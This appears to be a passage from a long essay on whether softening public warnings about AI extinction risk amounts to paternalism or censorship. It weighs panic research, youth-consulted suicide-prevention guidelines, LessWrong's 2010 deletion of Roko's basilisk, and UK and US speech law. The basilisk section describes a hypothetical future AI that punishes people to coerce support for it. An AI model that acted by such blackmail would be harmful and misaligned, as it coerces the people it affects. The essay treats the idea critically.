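The objection is strongest when the information affects major life decisions. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within ten years might save less, put off having children or vote differently. They can't make those decisions properly if an author has understated the risk to be kind. Followers of Kant would say this fails to respect them as people who can reason for themselves. Someone who cares only about consequences could also object, because if being treated as an independent adult is part of a good life, a comforting falsehood might leave a person worse off even if it makes them feel better.

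The objection applies most strongly to people who know something that the public can't find out. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the utility didn't tell residents or even government officials how serious the situation was. Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Jacob Coxon says that AI executives sound more sensible in the press than in private. If they do this to keep the public calm, it is the same kind of paternalism. Doing it to protect their companies would be no better, though it wouldn't be paternalistic.

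Critics can also use the wish to protect people as an argument against the warnings themselves. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, has called the combined warnings about jobs and extinction "extremely destructive". Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction.

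Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) notes that LeCun also thinks the fears are wrong, and his case depends on that. People should correct mistaken fears whether or not any student is depressed. But if the fears are right, the students' depression is a reason to tell them carefully and offer support, and it can't justify telling them nothing.

### How rarely people panic

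Officials often justify withholding bad news by saying that people would panic. In September 2020 it emerged that Donald Trump had played down COVID-19 for this reason. In Global Health NOW's *Do Societies Panic?* (2020), public health experts replied that societies rarely panic and that fear spreads when people have too little information.

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. During a fire at a Kentucky supper club in 1977, staff told about 1,200 people in the main room to leave. Most filed calmly towards the exits, and some began pushing and screaming only when smoke and flames reached them. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke argues that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt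 urgency sooner.

In a survey by Drury and colleagues, police officers, safety professionals and stewards at sports events believed in "mass panic", as did members of the public. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) describes how this belief leads agencies to restrict information, and cites research in which people who felt uninformed became more anxious and distressed.

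There is less evidence on how often the belief leads to bad decisions. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) found 21 relevant sources, 13 of them theoretical. Only one source directly compared the strategies preferred by people who believed in disaster myths and people who didn't.

The panic research is a good reason not to hide a danger for the sake of public order, but it provides little evidence about despair. By "panic", Clarke means reckless flight, sometimes at other people's expense. Someone who lies awake for a month thinking about extinction hasn't panicked in this sense. Clarke recommends a book about Hiroshima, commenting that resignation and depression were more common there than panic. *Research on influencing factors of public panic during infectious disease pandemics* instead applies the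 word to anxiety and distress, so the claim that "the public doesn't panic" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

People in a fire also have each other. Drury and colleagues think survivors cooperate largely because shared danger makes them feel like members of one group. A teenager alone in bed reading about extinction may not feel part of such a group.

### Calling the fear psychosis

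"AI psychosis" usually refers to delusions that long conversations with a chatbot may trigger or strengthen in vulnerable people. A week after Coxon's post, the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel applied the term to belief in AI extinction. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he calls Coxon's claim preposterous and writes that Coxon is "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory".

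Hamiel has real arguments. He says that people who predict extinction rarely explain how it would happen, and that AI companies benefit from seeming powerful enough to cause it. These arguments would be just as strong without the word "psychosis". He doesn't mean it as a medical diagnosis, but it invites readers to dismiss Coxon without considering his reasons.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. But he also defends Coxon against false claims about his career, and distinguishes what Coxon was in a position to know from speculation.

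Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine AI experts who have issued similar warnings. They could all be wrong, but a belief that specialists hold for stated reasons isn't a sign of illness. Calling it one insults the experts, and it insults people with psychosis by using their condition as a term of abuse. It may also discourage frightened people from telling anyone, since they would expect to be called mad.

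Safe messaging can insult readers in the same way, though more politely. For example, a crisis line listed under an estimate of extinction risk could suggest that anyone who takes the estimate seriously needs treatment. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* (Thorn, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports that young Australians in suicide prevention workshops didn't want to identify themselves on social media as needing support. A notice can avoid the problem by describing the trouble someone is having rather than what they believe, as the support line in the revised script does.

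### How far the replies go

Defenders of safe messaging can say that it changes the form of a warning but not the facts. One test is whether a viewer of the revised video could still say how likely the researcher thinks extinction is, by when, and why, and the revised script passes. Tone carries some information, however, because an urgent voice shows how worried the speaker is. An author who adopts a calmer voice can say "This frightens me" to convey that worry.

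Defenders of the guidelines can also say that an author's choice of words restricts nobody. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to look after. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father has interfered with anyone's freedom. Similarly, viewers have no claim to the most frightening version of a script, and other authors can still publish one. This reply fails if the speaker is the only source of something people need to know, as the utility was at Three Mile Island. It also doesn't cover platforms that hide other people's posts, which raises the separate charge of censorship.

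Mill thought that anyone who wants to restrict a competent adult for their own good has to justify it, but that with a child the burden falls on those who object. This makes an age limit on a film that shows many people dying fairly easy to defend. It is much harder to justify keeping a 16-year-old from learning that some scientists expect AI to kill everyone, since the 16-year-old is close to voting age and has more years at stake than most adults. A public video also reaches both teenagers and adults, so removing facts for teenagers' sake would remove them for adults too. It is still reasonable to choose the video's pictures and wording with teenagers in mind.

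### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Even a practice that isn't paternalistic needs benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. A rough calculation with invented figures can show what this depends on.

Suppose 10 million people watch a video and one in a hundred of them (100,000) is vulnerable. If a change to the video spares one in a hundred of those vulnerable viewers a month of serious distress, it prevents 1,000 such months. But some people then miss a warning they would have wanted, either because they don't watch or because the author has left something out. Suppose missing it is a tenth as bad as a month of serious distress.

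| Change | Bad months prevented | People who miss the warning | Their loss, in bad months | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support link | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Calmer title that loses 1 viewer in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Calmer title that loses 1 viewer in 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Leaving out the estimate | 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000,000 | No |

Even under the generous assumption in the last row, that leaving out the estimate would spare every vulnerable viewer a bad month, leaving it out still falls short by a factor of ten.

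Audience size doesn't change any of the answers, because doubling the audience doubles both the benefit and the loss. So an author can't justify an omission just by pointing out that 150 million views must include many vulnerable people. The most important input is the share of the audience that loses something. With a hundred viewers for every vulnerable one, even a small loss to each viewer adds up to more than a large benefit to a few.

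Whether a calmer title is worth using depends on how many viewers it loses and how much distress it prevents among vulnerable viewers. Nobody has measured either for AI catastrophe content. If the title loses one viewer in a hundred, it has to spare more than one in ten vulnerable viewers a bad month to be worth it. A channel could measure the loss of viewers by showing different titles to different people, but measuring the effect on distress would require a proper trial.

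People will disagree about how bad it is to miss the warning. Someone who thinks public pressure could prevent extinction will consider it far worse than a tenth of a bad month, and someone who thinks the warning is false may see no loss at all. A strict Kantian would refuse to apply this calculation to lying, because on that view deceiving an adult is wrong however much distress it prevents.

### #chatsafe and consent

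Interference isn't paternalistic if the people affected have agreed to it. An author can't ask every viewer, but guideline writers can ask some of the people the rules are meant to protect, as Orygen did for its #chatsafe guidelines.

*#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) drew on a panel of 74 young people, most of whom had experience of self-harm or suicide, and a panel of 29 suicide-prevention professionals. The panels voted on 454 possible pieces of advice, and 191 got the required 80% approval from each.

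Neither panel could impose a rule on the other. The professionals were keener on telling young people not to post about self-harm and scars at all, while the young people were keener on giving responsibility to whoever was posting, for example by asking them to add trigger warnings. Neither idea got enough support. Robinson and colleagues included some information about warnings anyway, but made clear that the panels hadn't endorsed them.

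In the workshops that Thorn and colleagues ran for the campaign, young people wanted to choose what they saw and didn't want the language to be too directive. They also asked for visible links to support. So people in the age group that safe messaging is often meant to protect share some of the critics' dislike of being told what to do, but they don't object to being offered help.

This is weaker than real consent. Only 43 of the 74 young people on the panel completed both rounds of voting, and younger adolescents were under-represented. A few dozen volunteers can't consent on behalf of millions, but their votes can provide evidence of what people at risk would accept if someone explained the reasons to them. Some philosophers think that if anything justifies paternalism, it is this kind of hypothetical agreement.

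Agreement also doesn't show that the advice works. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshops with another 107 young people shaped two Instagram campaigns, which reached 950,000 and 818,000 young Australians. The effect of seeing those posts is still unknown, and the results of a randomised trial of #chatsafe are not yet out.

Asking people has its own risks. In the earlier workshops, 8 of the 131 participants who filled in a survey said taking part had made them feel suicidal, although nobody had asked them beforehand how they felt. In the later ones, 2 of 87 said it had made them feel suicidal or want to self-harm. In both sets of workshops, a psychologist was on call, participants were asked for a plan in case they became distressed, and anyone under 18 needed a parent's consent. La Sala and colleagues warn that all this takes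 a lot of staff time and money.

A similar process for AI catastrophe content would need a panel of suicide-prevention professionals and a panel of people whom such content has badly frightened. It would also need a third panel of ordinary adults who want to hear the warnings in full. These adults would lose the most if the warnings were softened, and the other two panels might approve rules that the third would reject.

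## The objection that safe messaging is censorship

A moderator who deletes someone else's video stops another person from speaking, while an author who cuts a frightening scene from their own video does not, though both may want to protect viewers. People who call safe messaging censorship often treat these two acts as the same. Defenders of safe messaging can wrongly assume that advice for authors will never become a reason to silence them.

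Censorship occurs when someone who controls a channel stops a willing speaker from reaching willing listeners because of the speaker's ideas. Deleting spam doesn't count. Neither does an author's decision to leave something out, unless the author fears punishment for including it.

| Restriction | Example | Can the author still reach willing readers? | Is it censorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own restraint | An author leaves an invented scene out of a video | Yes | No |
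| Community norm | Forum users ask each other to say what readers can do | Yes | Only if people who break the norm face punishment |
| Moderator's deletion | A moderator removes a post because its argument scares people | Only elsewhere | Yes, on a small scale |
| Platform's demotion | A platform stops recommending videos that predict extinction | Some of them | Yes, if it targets a view |
| Legal ban | A government makes it a crime to publish an estimate of the risk | No | Yes |

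Demotion is the hardest to classify. Limiting how many similar videos appear in a row doesn't suppress an idea if the limit applies to every subject, but demoting videos that predict extinction and not videos that deny it does. The creator of a demoted video may never find out, because they see only a low view count.

The practices in the revised video script all belong in the first row, but the serious form of the objection is that they won't stay there.

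### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case of a moderator deleting a post about AI partly to protect readers happened on LessWrong in July 2010. The post imagined a future AI that punishes people. Its argument doesn't work, but it reportedly gave one person terrible nightmares.

A user called Roko suggested that such an AI might punish anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival and hadn't given all their spare income to reduce them. Expecting punishment would make people give more, which would help bring the AI about. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, so it became known as a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* explains that other users rejected the argument because, once the AI existed, punishing people for past decisions would waste its resources and change nothing. Roko himself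 thought the argument was a reason never to build that kind of AI, not a reason to donate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for several years. He said at the time that he didn't want the post to give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. Only the first reason concerns safe messaging, so the case is a partial precedent at best.

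Users wanted to know what the rule was. One pointed out that LessWrong's arguments against religion could drive some believers into a psychological crisis, and that another post about AI might well have made readers lose a night's sleep, yet both were still up. This user asked which kinds of psychological harm were enough to put a topic off limits, and whether there was an official policy. Someone who had been defending the concern about vulnerable readers admitted they had no satisfactory answer.

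The users also disagreed about how much harm the deletion had done. One with US legal training thought it did very little, since a site owner has far less power than a government and people could discuss the idea elsewhere. Others were upset because they hadn't expected LessWrong to delete posts. In *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, a user described their protest. They had vowed to raise the risk to humanity's survival by 0.0001% if anyone censored a post or comment, and said they had done so after Yudkowsky deleted one. With about 7 billion people alive, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 7,000 deaths on average. It's hard to believe they had really done it, or to see how it would have defended free speech.

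LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made the idea famous. Outside websites wrote about it, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it, and in 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Because LessWrong users couldn't discuss it on their own site, they had little chance to explain that most of them had never believed it. Some outlets got the argument backwards and reported it as a demand to help build the AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, blames much of this on the site's moderation and says that the ban has ended.

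In a longer account on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly" and had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some unknown variant might be. He thought reading about such ideas could do nobody any good, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger. That reasoning doesn't extend to warnings about extinction, which people can use when they vote or choose a career.

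I don't think we can tell from the basilisk incident how often suppression fails, let alone conclude that deletion always backfires. LessWrong's own account warns against drawing strong conclusions from such an unusual incident. A commenter on the later LessWrong post objected that nobody hears about censorship that works, and said that a bot on one large Reddit forum had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was conspicuous, which at least let people argue about it.

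### Whether advice about form becomes a rule about content

Critics of voluntary guidelines can predict that advice about wording will turn into limits on what people may say, and that people who dislike a warning will use readers' welfare as a pretext for suppressing it. They can also predict that, if the danger is real, the resulting silence will lead to deaths.

Suicide reporting is a partial test of this objection, because journalists have had guidelines for decades. WHO's advice is still mostly about how to cover a suicide. Newspapers also feel free to ignore it, and Canadian journalists published a rival guide that disputed the science. Since journalists can break the guidelines and criticize them in print, the guidelines don't restrict speech much.

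Austria's 1987 campaign also asked newspapers for less coverage, which was a request about content from the start. Research on the guidelines mostly measures what newspapers print, so it wouldn't include a story that an editor dropped out of caution.

There is clearer evidence that voluntary practices are becoming compulsory. Mondaq's *Ofcom updates guidance on protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* lists signposting for children who search for, post, share or report such material among the measures in the British regulator's codes. The change is notable, although the rule requires platforms to add information rather than remove it.

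Some rules about form are unlikely to turn into rules about content, because the form is easy to separate from the content. In a discussion of LessWrong's *Meta deletion policy*, commenters argued about an episode of *Pokémon* whose flashing lights sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital. According to an account that one of them quoted, several television stations replayed the flashes in their news reports and more children fell ill, though the same account attributes many of the cases to mass hysteria. The stations could have told the whole story without showing the flashes. But in a statement like "Nothing can stop AI from killing us", the claim itself is the distressing part.

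British regulators already work with similar themes. Ofcom's *Note from expert roundtable on ‘depressive content’* records an August 2024 meeting with Samaritans and three other organisations. One takeaway was that hopelessness, pointlessness and the feeling of being a burden can help identify mental health content that harms children. This is sensible for posts about someone's own despair. But a moderator or software looking for "pointlessness" could also flag a 16-year-old's post asking whether exams matter if AI is about to take over, and that is the best reason to take the drift prediction seriously.

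Yudkowsky wrote LessWrong's *Meta deletion policy* to set down the informal rules he had been using. A commenter noted that its clause on deleting dangerous information specifically excluded "mental health reasons". Another commenter feared "evaporative cooling", in which people who object to a rule leave, so the next rule meets less resistance. A small forum could plausibly drift this way, but it seems less likely among writers who publish on their own channels, because they share no forum for objectors to leave.

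### Readers' welfare as a pretext

Many people wanted less talk of extinction in 2026, so their arguments show whether they relied on concern for readers.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, comes closest among the commentators. He accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", which he calls hypocritical, cynical and damaging to the mental health of tens of millions of people. But he mainly argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they should stop building them and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety to enrich their shareholders. Adding a helpline or a calmer title wouldn't address either complaint.

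Newport compares AI companies to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames and keeps selling them. This is a good argument against selling the trucks but a weaker one against the announcement, because drivers would still want to know about the danger. A commenter on his post made a similar point about fossil fuel companies, which knew their products did harm and worked hard to hide it. Newport wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their tools and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage. If they did that while privately fearing a catastrophe, the public would be less anxious, but only because it knew less about the companies' concerns.

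Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, worries mainly that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and sexual images of children. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. The present dangers are frightening too, and he doesn't ask anyone to report them more gently. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among readers, but their experiments can't show whether it affects legislators, who have less time to spare.

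Ball wants harder questions. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything else. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that others should challenge its story. An editor who follows safe messaging could agree with much of this, because an estimate is easier to question when the reasons and uncertainty are given alongside it.

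Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning about AI can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he urges readers to be suspicious of such warnings, but he doesn't ask anyone to stop making them.

Jensen Huang's objection to AI doom narratives is more plausibly a pretext, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on. TechSpot quotes him saying that end-of-the-world narratives are "not helpful to people", nor to the industry, society or governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot…'* (2026) adds his complaint that pessimism scares people away from investing in AI, including in making it safer. One Slashdot reader took him to mean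 that the pessimism was costing him money.

That may be unfair to Huang, who has also said it is too simplistic to dismiss either side. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reports that he told a conference in March, "Warning is good, scaring is less good". A suicide-prevention specialist could have said the same because some listeners are ill, but Huang's reason was that the technology is "too important to us".

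To distinguish a concern about how a warning is presented from an objection to the warning itself, one can ask what would satisfy the person making the request. The Effective Altruism Forum user tcelferact, who asked for less distressing posts, was satisfied by a harrowing article because it told readers what to do. Someone who objects to every version of a warning, however carefully worded, is objecting to its message. It also helps to check whether they show the same concern about frightening messages they agree with.

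So far, people who want less extinction talk have mostly said openly that it is false, distracting or self-serving. Yann LeCun made that kind of argument even when he remarked on depressed students. Some of Coxon's attackers didn't argue about the danger at all. Marcus describes a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. It is mildly reassuring that critics have mostly not used concern for vulnerable people as a pretext, but that may only be because they had no official guideline to cite. A guideline carrying a suicide-prevention body's name would discredit a speaker much more effectively than a rumour.

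### What silence could cost

If the danger is real and public pressure can reduce it, even slightly weaker warnings could do great harm. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, and silence lowers the chance of getting the treaty by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, silence would then lead to 800,000 deaths on average. Both inputs are invented, but the expected number of deaths would be negligible only if they were far too high.

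This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. During the basilisk dispute, someone defended the deletion by saying that a post which raised the chance of an AI disaster by a trillionth of a percent almost certainly wasn't worth it. That increase amounts to an expected loss of less than a ten-thousandth of one life among people alive at the time. The argument works only if it also counts a vast number of future people, and then it would justify deleting almost anything. Another user replied that nobody could tell whether the post raised the chance or lowered it.

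The calculation is a strong argument against suppressing warnings but a weak one against rewording them, since the revised script keeps the estimate, the date and the reasons. It would apply to safe messaging if the rules were so tiresome that some authors dropped the subject. That could happen with a fourteen-item checklist and a public score, but it seems unlikely with half a page of advice.

If the warnings are false, silence causes no deaths, but people lose the chance to find out why they are false. One LessWrong user argued that Roko's basilisk post deserved no protection because it was either false or something no informed person would want to read. Someone replied that the ban also covered true statements about why the post was wrong. John Stuart Mill made much the same case for free discussion in *On Liberty*, and the years of confusion about what Roko had said suggest that Mill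 and the person who replied had a point.

### The law on distressing but legal speech

Early drafts of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 would have given the largest platforms duties about content that was "legal but harmful" to adults. According to the UK government's *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, ministers dropped those duties in November 2022 because they might have led companies to remove too much. Ministers also wanted to prevent future governments from influencing what private companies do about legal speech.

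That second worry is a political version of the drift argument. Slaughter and May's *UK government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content* describes a letter in which nine senior Conservatives warned that a later government, perhaps a Labour one, could use the bill to restrict speech. Labour called the decision to scrap the proposals a "major weakening" of the bill, and Samaritans, which runs Britain's best-known crisis line, also criticised it, according to The Independent's *Government accused of ‘weakening’ Online Safety Bill*.

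Ministers also abandoned a planned offence of sending a message with the intention of causing at least "serious distress" without a reasonable excuse. Most people who warn about AI intend to inform, so they would probably have been safe, but a prosecutor might have tried to use it against a video made to terrify people. The government kept an offence of sending a message that one knows to be false, with the intention of causing harm, which does not cover an author who is honestly mistaken about extinction.

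In place of the dropped duties, the government promised adults tools for avoiding certain content, clear terms of service and a right to appeal when a platform removes something. Platforms could still set whatever terms they liked, so one could ban videos about extinction if its terms said so and it applied them consistently.

Platforms must still protect children from legal content that could seriously harm them, and the government said that Ofcom would be able to fine companies up to 10% of their annual turnover. LBC reports that the regulator has criticised TikTok and YouTube for failing to commit to significant changes to children's feeds. Ofcom must respect freedom of expression, so any limit must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. But a fine of that size gives companies a reason to demote anything doubtful, which is the incentive that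 ministers removed for adults. If a company can't tell which users are under 18, it will demote the same videos for adults too.

Brookings' *U.K. government purges legal but harmful provisions* notes that US law protects speech more strongly. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop LessWrong or YouTube from deleting a post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the Supreme Court's justices also treated the way platforms curate their main feeds as the platforms' own protected expression. But the court held in *NRA v. Vullo*, also in 2024, that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech for them.

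Distress alone rarely justifies restricting speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a dead Marine sued a church whose members had picketed near the funeral with hateful signs. The Supreme Court ruled for the church because the signs dealt mainly with public issues and the picketers stood on public land. A calm video about extinction has a much stronger claim to protection than those signs did.

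Even a law to protect American children would be hard to defend in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the majority said the research showed at best a correlation between violent games and small effects. The evidence that AI catastrophe content harms teenagers is even weaker. Sexual material is an exception, and in 2025 the court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but that exception would not cover Hubinger's estimate.

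### Making the rules harder to misuse

Safe messaging doesn't have to remove any information. Ofcom's guidance on content harmful to children opens with a content warning and a list of helplines, then describes the harmful content in as much detail as platforms need. Critics who want every fact about AI risk made public have no reason to object if an author writing about it does the same.

Keeping the guidelines voluntary deals with most of the remaining worry. The guidelines could state that they are advice for people writing about AI, not a reason to remove, demote or refuse to publish anyone's work. A platform that used them that way couldn't then claim to be following them.

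Publishing the rules in advance helps when someone has the power to delete content. In 2010, LessWrong users had no written rules to appeal to. When Yudkowsky later wrote his rules down, people could point out gaps before the next dispute. One suggested that moderators send authors the text of anything they delete, which is a good idea for any forum because the author can then publish it elsewhere. Written rules help less when moderators can ignore them, and one commenter wanted the policy to say that moderators could still delete anything.

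The rules should also apply to every side. "Don't present a guess as a certainty" rules out both the headline "AI Will Kill Us All" and a promise that AI will cure every disease within ten years. It also counts against Marcus's sceptical headline, which states without qualification that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030. A guideline writer who enforces the rule against only one of these is taking sides on how dangerous AI is.

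The advice against hopelessness cues can't be neutral between viewpoints, because "nothing anyone does will help" is an opinion that some people sincerely hold. An editor can ask them to explain how they know this and can publish a different view beside theirs. But a platform that deleted the opinion would be censoring it, even if the motive was kind.
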